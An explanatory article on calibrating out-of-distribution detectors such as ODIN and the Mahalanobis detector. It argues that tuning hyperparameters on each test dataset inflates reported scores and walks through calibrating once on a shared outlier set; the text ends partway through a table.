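# Calibrating out-of-distribution detectors on one shared outlier set instead of on each test dataset

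## What an out-of-distribution detector does and which settings it needs

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector is meant to flag inputs unrelated to a classifier's task so that a person or a fallback system can take over. These inputs are called OOD data, and inputs of the kind the classifier learned from are called in-distribution (ID) data. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for comparing detectors, covers 40 methods.

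Most detectors have settings that someone must choose before the detector can run. In early papers, researchers chose new settings for each outlier dataset they tested on. The alternative is to choose the settings once, using a single shared set of outliers, and keep them fixed. The two practices can give very different results for how well a detector works because of how the settings affect its output.

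### A score and a threshold

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, among them airplane, bird and truck. A classifier trained on it has one output for each class and no output for pictures that belong to none of them. It will therefore label a picture from SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, as an airplane, a truck or another of the ten classes.

A classifier's confidence doesn't reliably show whether an input is OOD. Classifiers turn their raw outputs, called logits, into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum. Because exponentials grow fast, a logit modestly larger than the others gets a much larger probability. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and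 got an average confidence of 91%. They also found that OOD inputs tend to get lower confidence than ID inputs, even when both figures are high, and this difference is enough to build a detector on.

A detector computes a score $S(x)$ for each input $x$, where a higher score means the input is more likely ID. It accepts $x$ as ID if $S(x)$ is at least a threshold $\lambda$ and flags it as OOD otherwise. With a good score, most CIFAR-10 photographs land above the threshold and most SVHN house numbers below it. Zhang and colleagues class SVHN as "far-OOD" for a CIFAR-10 classifier, one of the easier cases, because digits differ from animals and vehicles in both meaning and low-level image statistics.

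### AUROC and FPR95

Papers report a detector's AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, rather than its accuracy. Accuracy depends on the chosen threshold, and if nearly all inputs are ID, a detector that accepts everything looks accurate. The curve plots the share of ID inputs accepted against the share of OOD inputs accepted, over all possible thresholds. The area under it equals the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input, so a perfect detector reaches 100% and random scores give 50%.

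The other common measure, FPR95, is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts at the single threshold where it accepts 95% of ID inputs. Lower is better.

Suppose five CIFAR-10 images (ID) score 0.98, 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60, and four house numbers (OOD) score 0.85, 0.70, 0.50 and 0.40. The top three CIFAR-10 images score higher than all four house numbers, the fourth scores higher than three of them, and the fifth scores higher than two. The ID image therefore scores higher in 17 of the 20 possible ID-OOD pairs, which gives an AUROC of 85%. For FPR95, the threshold must accept at least 95% of the ID images. With only five images, it has to accept all of them, so the threshold is 0.60. Two of the four house numbers also pass, so FPR95 is 50% even though AUROC is 85%.

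Papers differ on whether ID or OOD inputs get the higher score and count as the positive class. Zhang and colleagues choose OOD inputs, as do Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*. The choice doesn't affect AUROC, but it changes FPR95. When OOD is the positive class, FPR95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of outliers. To catch all four house numbers in the example, the detector has to flag every image scoring up to 0.85, which includes two of the five CIFAR-10 images, or 40%. A table should not mix the two versions of FPR95.

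### Why the threshold is the easy part

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. In the example, raising it from 0.60 to 0.75 lets one house number pass instead of two, but also causes one CIFAR-10 image to be rejected. AUROC stays at 85% because the scores don't change.

Setting the threshold requires no outliers. One scores a batch of ID images and sets the threshold at the value that 95% of the scores reach or exceed. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, state that their threshold does not depend on OOD data. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) uses the same method on ID distances, but the user chooses the error rate, which is the share of ID data that falls outside the threshold.

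A hyperparameter is a setting that changes the score itself. It usually shifts some inputs' scores more than others, so the order of the inputs changes. Suppose a setting raises the lowest-scoring CIFAR-10 image from 0.60 to 0.75 and leaves the other scores unchanged. AUROC rises to 90% and FPR95 drops to 25%. But a different setting might also raise the scores of the house numbers, and the ID scores alone would not reveal it. Comparing two settings by AUROC or FPR95 therefore requires outliers or a stand-in for them.

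"Calibration" here means choosing a detector's hyperparameters, although in much of machine learning it means matching a classifier's confidence to its accuracy. Many detectors still rely on tunable hyperparameters, as *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) notes, and that paper reserves one ID and one OOD validation set for choosing them. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026) addresses how to choose them when no outliers are available.

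### ODIN

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, which Hendrycks and Gimpel used. It is the probability that the classifier gives to its predicted class, and it has no hyperparameters. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) added two hyperparameters to this score in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* and called the result ODIN. ODIN is a post-hoc detector, which means it works on a trained classifier without retraining it.

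ODIN first divides the logits $f_i(x)$ by a temperature $T$ before the softmax. With $N$ classes,

$$S_i(x;T) = \frac{\exp(f_i(x)/T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(f_j(x)/T)}.$$

It then nudges every pixel of the image by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the probability of the predicted class $\hat{y}$:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log S_{\hat{y}}(x;T)\big).$$

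Finally, it runs the altered image through the network again and takes the largest of the new probabilities, $\max_i S_i(\tilde{x};T)$, as the score. With $T = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0$, this score is the maximum softmax probability.

Dividing the logits by a temperature can reverse the order of two images' scores. Suppose a classifier with three classes gives a photograph of a dog logits of 10 for dog, 8 for cat and 0 for truck, and gives an outlier logits of 10, 7 and 7. At $T = 1$ the outlier scores 0.909 and the dog 0.881, although the dog should score higher. At $T = 1000$ the dog scores 0.3347 and the outlier 0.3340, which is the correct order. The two scores are nearly equal, but AUROC depends only on their order.

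Liang and colleagues explain the effect with a series expansion. When $T$ is large, the score rises with

$$U_1 - \frac{U_2}{2T},$$

where $U_1$ is the average gap between the largest logit and the others, and $U_2$ is the average of the squared gaps. ID images tend to have a larger $U_1$, which raises their scores. At a given $U_1$ they also tend to have a larger $U_2$, because some classes resemble each other and others do not, and this lowers their scores. In the example, $U_1$ is 6 for the dog and 3 for the outlier, while $U_2$ is 52 and 9. A high temperature shrinks the harmful term until $U_1$ decides nearly everything. In their experiments the benefit levelled off above a temperature of about 100.

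The input step works through the gradient. To a first approximation,

$$\log S_{\hat{y}}(\tilde{x};T) \approx \log S_{\hat{y}}(x;T) + \varepsilon\,\lVert\nabla_x \log S_{\hat{y}}(x;T)\rVert_1,$$

so an image with a larger gradient gets a larger lift. Liang and colleagues observed that CIFAR-10 images tend to have larger gradients than images from most of their outlier datasets. That is a regularity about particular datasets and nothing guarantees it for the next one. The approximation also fails when $\varepsilon$ grows too large, and detection then gets worse.

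ODIN has two hyperparameters, temperature and step size. Liang and colleagues tried 10 temperatures between 1 and 1000 and 21 step sizes between 0 and 0.004. For each OOD test dataset, they picked whichever of the 210 combinations performed best on held-out images from that dataset.

### The Mahalanobis detector

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, look inside the network instead of at its output. Let $h(x)$ be the feature vector of an image in the penultimate layer, the last one before the logits. From the training images they compute the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class $c$, and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that all classes share:

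$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_c \sum_{i:\,y_i=c} (h(x_i)-\mu_c)(h(x_i)-\mu_c)^\top,$$

where $n$ is the number of training images and $y_i$ is the class of image $x_i$. The score is minus the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

$$M(x) = \max_c \; -(h(x)-\mu_c)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h(x)-\mu_c).$$

The inverse covariance gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training features vary little. A house-number image whose features lie far from all ten class means gets a very negative score.

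If each class's features follow a Gaussian distribution with a shared covariance, the resulting class probabilities have exactly the form of a softmax classifier. A trained softmax network might well have such features, so the assumption is worth trying, but it may not hold. Sun, Ming and colleagues ran a normality test on the features of their own CIFAR-10 network, and every class failed it.

So far there is nothing to calibrate, since the means and the covariance come straight from the training data. The hyperparameters enter with two additions. One is an input step like ODIN's, which moves the image towards the nearest class mean:

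$$\hat{x} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x M(x)\big).$$

The other combines layers. The detector repeats the calculation, including the input step, at several depths of the network and takes the weighted sum $\sum_\ell \alpha_\ell M_\ell$, where $M_\ell$ is the result at layer $\ell$ and $\alpha_\ell$ is its weight. A logistic regression trained to separate ID images from outliers sets the weights.

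A detector that uses $L$ layers needs one step size and $L$ weights, as well as a choice of which layers to include. Lee and colleagues tried 11 step sizes from 0 to 0.2 and used the end of every block of the network. The weights can take any value, whereas ODIN's two settings are each chosen from a short list. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) describes such procedures in general terms as a fitting rule that takes ID and OOD examples and returns a score. The more freedom the rule has, the more closely the score can adapt to the particular outliers used in the fit.

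Lee and colleagues measured how much each addition contributes for a 34-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as the outliers. They report the share of outliers caught, which is converted to FPR95 in the table.

| Score | AUROC (%) | FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 89.88 | 67.53 |
| ODIN | 96.65 | 13.45 |
| Mahalanobis, no additions | 93.92 | 45.49 |
| Mahalanobis with input step | 98.30 | 7.74 |
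| Mahalanobis with layer weights | 98.37 | 8.55 |
| Mahalanobis with both | 99.14 | 3.58 |

The plain Mahalanobis distance beats the maximum softmax probability but does much worse than ODIN. The full Mahalanobis detector beats ODIN because of the parts that need calibration. Lee and colleagues calibrated those parts, and ODIN, on other images from SVHN itself.

### Detectors with a single setting, and one that retrains the classifier

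Several later post-hoc detectors need only one hyperparameter. Two of them alter the network's activations and then, by default, compute the energy score, $\log\sum_i \exp f_i(x)$, which has no hyperparameter of its own.

The first, *ReAct* (Sun, Guo and Li, 2021), caps every activation in the penultimate layer at a value $c$, because outliers often produce a few unusually large activations there. It sets $c$ at the $p$-th percentile of the activations on ID data, but those data do not determine $p$, and the choice strongly affects performance. For a classifier trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the average AUROC over four OOD datasets was 86.17% without a cap. Capping raised it to 92.95% at $p = 90$ but lowered it to 74.14% at $p = 65$.

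ASH removes small activations instead of trimming large ones. In *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022) set all of an input's activations below their $p$-th percentile to zero, then either scale up the rest or set them all to a single constant. They count $p$ as the only parameter, though the user must also choose a variant and a layer. The best $p$ they found for these two variants ranged from 65 to 95, depending on the variant and the ID dataset.

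The nearest-neighbour detector of Sun, Ming and colleagues makes no Gaussian assumption. It scales each feature vector to unit length and uses minus the distance to the $k$-th closest training image as the score. They tried ten values of $k$ between 1 and 5,000 and chose 50 for CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 classes.

Outlier Exposure is not post-hoc. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich train the classifier itself on a large set of outliers, which for CIFAR-10 came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web. They add a term to the usual training loss:

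$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\big[H(\mathcal{U};\,p(x'))\big].$$

Here $p(x)$ is the classifier's vector of class probabilities and $p_y(x)$ is the entry for the correct class. $H$ is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution $\mathcal{U}$ and the classifier's probabilities for an outlier $x'$. The added term is smallest when the classifier gives every class equal probability. The weight $\beta$ was 0.5 in the image experiments. This method uses outliers to train a whole network's weights, whereas calibrating ODIN uses them to pick two numbers.

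The choice of even two settings may matter a good deal. In the table above, ODIN's FPR95 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN is 54 percentage points lower than that of the maximum softmax probability. Sun, Ming and colleagues found a difference of only about 6 points between the same two scores on the same datasets, 53.78% against 59.66%. They used an 18-layer network, so the settings may not explain the whole discrepancy.

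## Tuning on every test dataset, and why the scores mislead

In early work on OOD detection, researchers usually chose a detector's hyperparameters separately for each OOD test dataset, using images held out from that dataset. Techapanurak, Suganuma and Okatani (2019), in *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity*, describe this per-test tuning as part of the usual evaluation of the time, which they call "one-vs-one" and which tests one ID dataset against one OOD dataset.

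### The procedure for ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector

Liang and colleagues tested ODIN on seven OOD datasets. Two are random noise, one with uniform and one with Gaussian pixel values. The other five come from three photograph collections: TinyImageNet, which covers 200 classes, and LSUN and iSUN, which show scenes. TinyImageNet and LSUN each appear twice, once cut into random patches of 32 by 32 pixels ("crop") and once shrunk to that size ("resize").

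They set aside 1,000 random images from each dataset, picked whichever of the 210 combinations had the lowest FPR95 on those images, and reported ODIN's performance with that combination on the rest of the dataset.

Lee and colleagues tuned the Mahalanobis detector in much the same way, on 1,000 validation images from each pair of ID and OOD datasets. They used cross-validation within this set to train the logistic regression that weights the layers. The regression gives weights near zero to layers that don't help separate ID from OOD images. Which layers help depends on the outliers. On a DenseNet (an image network) trained on CIFAR-10, Lee and colleagues found that early layers often gave better scores than the final one, and their examples include LSUN and TinyImageNet but not SVHN. A regression trained on LSUN would therefore probably weight the layers differently from one trained on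 SVHN.

Lee and colleagues objected in their introduction that tuning ODIN on OOD images is often impossible, because nobody has access to those images beforehand. They still tuned both detectors that way in their main comparison. They added a second comparison in which they tuned on adversarially altered ID images instead, and many of the scores fell.

### How far the chosen settings move

Liang and colleagues give a table of the step sizes they ended up with for two networks, a DenseNet and a Wide ResNet, each trained once on CIFAR-10 and once on CIFAR-100.

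| OOD dataset | DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet (crop) | 0.0014 | 0.0020 | 0.0005 | 0.0026 |
| TinyImageNet (resize) | 0.0014 | 0.0022 | 0.0011 | 0.0024 |
| LSUN (crop) | 0 | 0.0038 | 0 | 0.0038 |
| LSUN (resize) | 0.0014 | 0.0018 | 0.0006 | 0.0026 |
| iSUN | 0.0014 | 0.0020 | 0.0008 | 0.0026 |
| Uniform noise | 0.0014 | 0.0024 | 0.0014 | 0.0032 |
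| Gaussian noise | 0.0014 | 0.0028 | 0.0014 | 0.0032 |

The temperature was 1 for the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100 when tested on either kind of noise, and 1000 in every other case. Some of the Wide ResNet's step sizes, such as 0.0005 and 0.0011, fall between the 21 evenly spaced values the paper describes, so the search for that network was probably finer than stated.

LSUN crop is the exception among the seven datasets. Its best step size is zero for the classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, which means leaving out the input step, but the largest of the seven for those trained on CIFAR-100. LSUN resize comes from the same set of photographs, yet its best step size on the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100 is less than half as large. The best step size thus depends on how the images were prepared and on the classifier, as well as on what the images show. This fits how the input step works, since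 the gap between the gradients of ID images and those of outliers varies between datasets.

### One classifier, several detectors

Changing ODIN's temperature or step size makes a different detector, because it changes the score. Liang and colleagues' main results therefore come from 18 different detectors, although they appear to test one method on seven datasets. The results have 28 rows, seven for each of the four classifiers in the table above. For the Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the seven rows come from six detectors, and no single detector achieved all seven results.

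Anyone who deploys ODIN has to fix one temperature and one step size before the first image arrives. The system can't switch to the settings tuned on LSUN whenever an LSUN image comes in. Recognizing that the image came from LSUN would already identify it as OOD, so the detector would be unnecessary.

In *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know*, Meinke and Hein (2019) point out that using a separate validation set for each OOD dataset leads to a different classifier for each one. They call this unrealistic when the aim is good performance on outliers in general. For their comparison, they calibrated the methods once, on images from 80 Million Tiny Images.

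Running all the tuned detectors side by side and flagging an image if any of them flags it doesn't achieve the table's scores either. Each detector rejects 5% of ID images at its own threshold, so six of them together reject between 5% and 30%, depending on how much they agree. To get back to 5%, one has to lower the thresholds. Each detector then misses more outliers than its row in the table indicates, so the combination has to be tested as a new detector.

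Tuning on the test outliers is reasonable when the detector will face only those kinds of outliers in use. Suppose a camera above a conveyor belt will only ever see the products it was set up for or an empty belt. The factory can photograph the empty belt, tune on those pictures and trust the resulting score. But Techapanurak and colleagues argue that, given what OOD means, it is more natural to assume that the distribution of the outliers is unknown. Researchers who test on seven datasets of scenes, objects and noise presumably want to show that their detector works on outliers they haven't seen.

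### Held-out images share the quirks of their dataset

Liang and colleagues tuned and tested on different images, so a setting that happened to suit only the 1,000 tuning images would not have inflated their scores. The risk of this kind of overfitting was small anyway, because an FPR95 near 10% has a standard error of about one percentage point on 1,000 images. They also varied the number of tuning images from 200 to 2,000 and found that FPR95 tended to stabilise above about 1,000.

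The precaution doesn't help with traits that all images in a dataset share, since the tuning and test images both have them. For example, Techapanurak and colleagues found that the cropped TinyImageNet and LSUN images that Liang and colleagues distribute with their ODIN code have a black frame two pixels wide. A setting that separates framed images from unframed ones will do well on the 1,000 tuning images and equally well on the other 9,000, but it may not help detect outliers without a frame.

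The frame probably doesn't explain why LSUN crop is so unusual in the table of step sizes. TinyImageNet crop has the same frame, but on the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 it had the same step size as the datasets without one. Techapanurak and colleagues also reached the same conclusions from experiments with and without the frame. Still, many recent studies had used those images even though the black border is easy to see. Less visible traits of a collection, such as its resizing method, file compression or typical brightness, could have a similar effect without anyone noticing.

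To find out how much a detector gains from such traits, one has to hold out whole datasets instead of images.

### Why per-test tuning can only raise the average

The effect on a detector's average score follows from a short inequality. Let $A_d(\theta)$ be the AUROC on OOD dataset $d$ when the detector uses the settings $\theta$, and let there be $D$ datasets. Let $\theta_{\text{cal}}$ be the settings that someone picks by calibrating on a separate set of outliers. Then

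$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{d} \max_{\theta} A_d(\theta) \;\ge\; \max_{\theta} \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d} A_d(\theta) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d} A_d(\theta_{\text{cal}}).$$

The left-hand side is the average under per-test tuning, the middle is the best average any single setting can reach, and the right-hand side is the calibrated detector's average.

On each dataset, the setting with the best average has an AUROC no higher than the best AUROC that any setting reaches there. Averaging over the datasets preserves this, so the left inequality holds. Its two sides are equal only if one setting is the best on every dataset. The right inequality holds because $\theta_{\text{cal}}$ is one of the settings that the middle term maximizes over.

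An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be. Detector A has a hyperparameter with three possible settings, and detector B has none. The entries are AUROC in percent.

| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, setting 1 | 95 | 80 | 84 | 86.3 |
| A, setting 2 | 85 | 93 | 82 | 86.7 |
| A, setting 3 | 88 | 86 | 91 | 88.3 |
| A, tuned on each dataset | 95 | 93 | 91 | 93.0 |
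| B | 90 | 89 | 91 | 90.0 |

With per-test tuning, A beats B by 3 points on average and is at least as good on every dataset, so a paper would report A as the better detector. But nobody can deploy A as tuned here, because it uses setting 1 for the first dataset, setting 2 for the second and setting 3 for the third.

The best single setting gives A an average of 88.3, which is 4.7 points below 93.0. No calibration set can recover those points, because no single setting of A averages 93.0. With setting 3, A does not beat B on any of the three datasets.

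The person calibrating A doesn't know that setting 3 is the best. If the calibration outliers resemble dataset 2, setting 2 will look best and A's average will be 86.7. This lowers the average by another 1.7 points, though a better calibration set would reduce this second loss. B loses nothing at either stage because it has no setting to choose.

Adding more settings to the search also never lowers the left-hand side of the inequality, and often raises it. Per-test tuning therefore favours detectors with many hyperparameters. It gives ODIN an advantage over the maximum softmax probability, and probably helps the Mahalanobis detector, with its freely fitted layer weights, even more.

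In practice, papers deviate slightly from the formula. The best setting on 1,000 held-out images may not be the best on the remaining ones, so a reported score can fall a little short of the left-hand side. Liang and colleagues chose their settings by FPR95, which reverses the inequalities, and the setting with the lowest FPR95 need not have the highest AUROC. Logistic regression doesn't maximise AUROC directly either. These deviations don't change the direction of the bias much, because the tuning still fits each dataset separately.

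### ODIN's own test of the objection

Liang and colleagues anticipated part of this. They write that the choice of OOD images for tuning "appears to be unimportant", and they support this with an experiment in an appendix. They tuned ODIN on 1,000 images from one of the seven datasets, measured FPR95 on test images from all seven, and repeated this with each of the other datasets as the tuning set. Both classifiers were trained on CIFAR-10.

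We can use their figures to compute the terms of the inequality for a real detector. The table shows the average FPR95 over the seven datasets, where lower is better.

| Mean FPR95 over seven datasets (%) | DenseNet | Wide ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 31.6 | 28.1 |
| ODIN, tuned on each test dataset | 4.4 | 15.7 |
| ODIN, tuned once, best tuning set | 5.2 | 16.7 |
| ODIN, tuned once, worst tuning set | 8.2 | 19.5 |

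Liang and colleagues are right in their main claim that ODIN does far better than the maximum softmax probability, whichever dataset they tune it on. With a good tuning set, it scores only about one percentage point worse than when they tune it on each test dataset.

The choice of tuning set still matters, though. LSUN crop is the worst tuning set for both networks. On the DenseNet, tuning on it instead of on the test dataset raises FPR95 from 7.5% to 14.9% on TinyImageNet resize and from 6.3% to 12.6% on iSUN. When LSUN crop is the test dataset, FPR95 is 8.1% if ODIN is tuned on it and 13.8% if ODIN is tuned on any other set. Differences of this size hardly matter when comparing ODIN with the maximum softmax probability, which has an FPR95 of 31.6%, but they could easily change whether ODIN beats another strong detector.

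The experiment is also narrower than it looks, because on the DenseNet six of the seven tuning sets led to the same settings, a temperature of 1000 and a step size of 0.0014. Their results agree because they come from the same detector. The DenseNet half of the experiment therefore compares only two settings, one with an input step and one without. An intermediate setting might have done better on average than either.

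The datasets are also similar to each other. Two of the photograph collections appear in two versions each, and LSUN and iSUN both show scenes. Tuning on shrunken LSUN images and testing on shrunken iSUN images is not very different from tuning on the test dataset itself. The appendix includes no datasets of house numbers, textures or drawings.

Most importantly, Liang and colleagues did not repeat the experiment for classifiers trained on CIFAR-100. For the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, the chosen step sizes range from 0.0018 to 0.0038 and the temperature changes as well, so the tuning set may matter more. Errors are also more frequent. Even with per-test tuning, that DenseNet accepts 44.3% of the TinyImageNet resize images and 49.5% of those from iSUN.

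The result also does not carry over to other detectors. Meinke and Hein used a simpler Mahalanobis detector that uses only the penultimate layer and found that its results depended strongly on the step size, especially on CIFAR-10.

### Per-test scores as an upper bound

Per-test scores are still useful because, by the inequality, they are an upper bound on what a detector can achieve on those datasets with one fixed setting, apart from sampling error. If detector A, tuned on each test dataset, still scores lower on average than an untuned detector B, then A is worse than B on those datasets under any single setting, and we can conclude this without finding a calibration set. The scores mislead only when readers mistake the upper bound for expected performance.

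Researchers in domain generalization call this kind of score an "oracle" result. They train a classifier on data from several sources, called domains, and want it to work on a domain it has never seen. For example, a classifier trained to recognise animals in photographs from several camera locations may have to recognise them at a new location. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) compared 14 algorithms under three ways of choosing hyperparameters. The first uses held-out data from the training domains, the second leaves out one training domain at a time, and the third, which they label "oracle", uses data from the test domain itself. They argue that an algorithm without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete.

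*Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports a recommendation that researchers disclose when a result comes from oracle selection and limit their access to the test domain.

The term "oracle selection" is still in use. Lu, Zhu and Wang (2026) tested 16 algorithms in *HAROOD*, a benchmark for recognising human activities from sensor data, first with settings chosen on the training domains and then with oracle selection. They say that oracle selection is not a valid way to benchmark, and that they include it to find the best performance each algorithm can reach. It raised accuracy by nearly 2 percentage points. The ranking stayed largely the same, although training without any special method moved from 11th place to 8th with one type of network.

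That stability is only weak reassurance about OOD detection. Lu and colleagues searched 20 combinations of settings, so the search didn't give one algorithm a much better chance than another. In OOD detection, one detector may have no settings while another has several hundred.

The two fields also differ in how many classifiers they train. In domain generalization, researchers usually train a new classifier for each test domain, using all the other domains. Each row of a results table is therefore meant to have its own model, and oracle selection is flawed because it uses information from the test domain. In OOD detection, a single classifier is tested on all the outlier datasets. Per-test tuning also uses information from the test data, and it splits what should be one detector into several.

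Early OOD papers were open about tuning on each test dataset. Liang and colleagues describe it in their main text and publish every setting, and Lee and colleagues mark which of their scores come from validation on OOD images. Both papers also report scores for settings chosen without the test dataset, Liang and colleagues in their appendix and Lee and colleagues beside their main results. But the improvements that Liang and colleagues quote in their abstract, and Lee and colleagues in their introduction, come from this tuning.

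### Choosing the best setting per artefact in 2026

Some researchers still select settings separately for each kind of outlier, and they can have good reasons. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied how the colour of an unexpected object affects whether detectors flag it. One of their classifiers separates malignant from benign skin lesions, and the outliers are photographs with ink marks or colour charts next to the lesion. They found that most detectors detected these artefacts more easily when their colour resembled the lesion's.

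The study covers 40 detection methods in 3,795 configurations. For each type of artefact, Anthony and colleagues chose the configuration that performed best on that artefact, averaged over 25 training runs. To explain this choice, they give the example of the Mahalanobis detector, which they applied to one layer at a time. On most layers of their 18-layer network, red ink was easier to detect than purple or black ink, but on some layers the difference disappeared. A study that used only one of those layers would have missed the effect. They also cite earlier work in which the best layer for detecting one artefact with the Mahalanobis distance was the worst for another.

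Anthony and colleagues asked whether colour matters even when each detector is at its best, so it made sense to give each artefact its most favourable configuration. But the difference between two best cases may not equal the difference that a single deployed detector would show. They partly address this with a separate significance test comparing red and green ink on the same layer of the network, and the difference between the colours remained ($p = 3.28 \times 10^{-6}$).

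The same tables would be a poor guide for a hospital that wants to choose a detector. On the 18-layer network, the nearest-neighbour detector was tuned over 330 configurations for each artefact, while the maximum softmax probability had only one. The hospital would have to choose one configuration without knowing what colour of ink it will encounter.

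## Calibrating once on a shared outlier set, step by step

In 2019, Meinke and Hein chose the hyperparameters of every method on one subset of 80 Million Tiny Images instead of tuning them on each test dataset. They then tested the methods on other datasets, and call this comparison "fair and realistic". It is fair because all methods get their settings from the same images, and realistic because a deployed detector also has fixed settings.

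They applied the rule to ten methods and five ID datasets. For example, they tested their CIFAR-10 classifier on house numbers from SVHN, CIFAR-100 images, classrooms from LSUN, ImageNet photographs and two kinds of noise. ODIN used the same temperature and step size for all six.

### The procedure for ODIN

Here is the rule applied to ODIN on CIFAR-10, using the search grid from Liang and colleagues and the validation set sizes from Zhang and colleagues.

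1. Train the classifier, then leave it unchanged. Every post-hoc detector in the comparison works on this network.
2. Set aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 images that the classifier has not trained on. Classifiers tend to be more confident on their training images, which would make the ID scores look too high. Zhang and colleagues take the 1,000 from the 10,000 official test images and test on the other 9,000.
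3. Remove pictures of ID classes from the shared set, then draw 1,000 outliers from what remains.
4. List the settings to try for every method before running any of them. For ODIN, these are the 210 combinations of temperature and step size.
5. Decide whether to select by AUROC or by FPR95. Compute that measure for each setting on the 2,000 images and keep the best setting.
6. Freeze the setting and place the threshold so that 950 of the 1,000 ID images pass.
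7. Score the test datasets with the frozen detector. They should share no images or classes with the calibration outliers.

A new classifier means starting again, since the best settings differ between networks.

The search requires ODIN to score 2,000 images under 210 combinations of temperature and step size, which makes 420,000 scores. Computing each score separately takes a forward pass through the network, a backward pass for the gradient and another forward pass on the altered image, for a total of 840,000 forward and 420,000 backward passes. Many of these passes can be reused. The original logits don't depend on the temperature or the step size, so each image needs only one forward pass to compute them. The gradient depends on the temperature but not on the step size, so ten backward passes per image are enough. Only combinations with a nonzero step size alter the image, and each of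 these needs a new forward pass. This reduces the total to 402,000 forward and 20,000 backward passes.

Per-test tuning on Liang and colleagues' seven datasets would require 1.68 million scores, four times as many as tuning on one shared set, assuming 1,000 outliers from each dataset and the same 1,000 ID images throughout.

The threshold from step 6 will not accept exactly 95% of new ID images. With 1,000 validation images, the standard error of the acceptance rate is about 0.7 percentage points. Researchers can avoid this error in a paper by computing FPR95 with a threshold taken from the ID test images, which still uses no outliers, but this isn't possible for a deployed detector.

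Step 7 is hard to satisfy completely. For the CIFAR benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues calibrate on 1,000 images from 20 TinyImageNet classes and use the remaining classes as one of six test datasets. The classes don't overlap, but the images come from the same collection and were resized and compressed in the same way. The TinyImageNet result may therefore be somewhat too favourable, though the other five datasets don't have this problem. Meinke and Hein's protocol has a similar weakness, because CIFAR-100 is a subset of Tiny Images.

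### Selecting by AUROC or by FPR95

The choice of measure can matter because AUROC and FPR95 can rank settings of the same detector differently. Kim, Yoon and Jin (2026), in *Anti-Coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, propose a detector that multiplies the features of the penultimate layer by a factor before computing the energy score. A penalty makes the factor smaller when many features count against the predicted class. On ViT-B/16, a transformer network trained on ImageNet, the version with the penalty reached an average AUROC of 82.92% over five OOD datasets, against 81.59% without it. But FPR95 was worse with the penalty, at 63.18% against 61.10%. Both versions were on the search grid, and Kim and colleagues selected by AUROC. These are test results, so they don't show which version would have had the better FPR95 on the validation images.

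AUROC depends on how the detector ranks every pair of an ID image and an outlier. A setting can therefore raise AUROC by reordering images far above the threshold, which the detector accepts anyway. Those changes don't affect FPR95, so someone who plans to accept 95% of ID images has a good reason to select settings by FPR95.

FPR95 is a noisy metric. When it is near 50%, its standard error on 1,000 outliers is about 1.6 percentage points, and the threshold adds more error because it depends on the few dozen lowest ID scores. If several of the 210 settings have FPR95 values within a point or two of each other, the one that measures lowest may do so only by chance. Using ten times as many validation images reduces the error only by a factor of about three.

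Either measure is defensible if the researchers choose it before testing. If they try both and keep the one with better test scores, they are tuning on the test data again.

### Similar search effort

Even with a common calibration set, a comparison can be unfair if one method's settings are searched much more thoroughly than another's. Kim and colleagues calibrated every method by AUROC on the validation images of Zhang and colleagues, which for ImageNet are 5,000 ID images and 1,763 outliers. They publish each method's grid and the values selected for each of ten networks, so readers can easily check how thorough each search was.

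The table shows five of their methods on two networks. SCALE, which Kim and colleagues build on, multiplies all features by a factor that depends on how much of the total activation lies in the largest ones. VRA caps large activations, as ReAct does, and also sets small ones to zero. LAPS clips each feature to its own range. The table gives percentiles as fractions.

| Method | Settings tried | Selected for ResNet-50 | Selected for ViT-B/16 | AUROC on ViT-B/16 (%) |
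|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 3 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 78.71 |
| SCALE | 7 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 68.31 |
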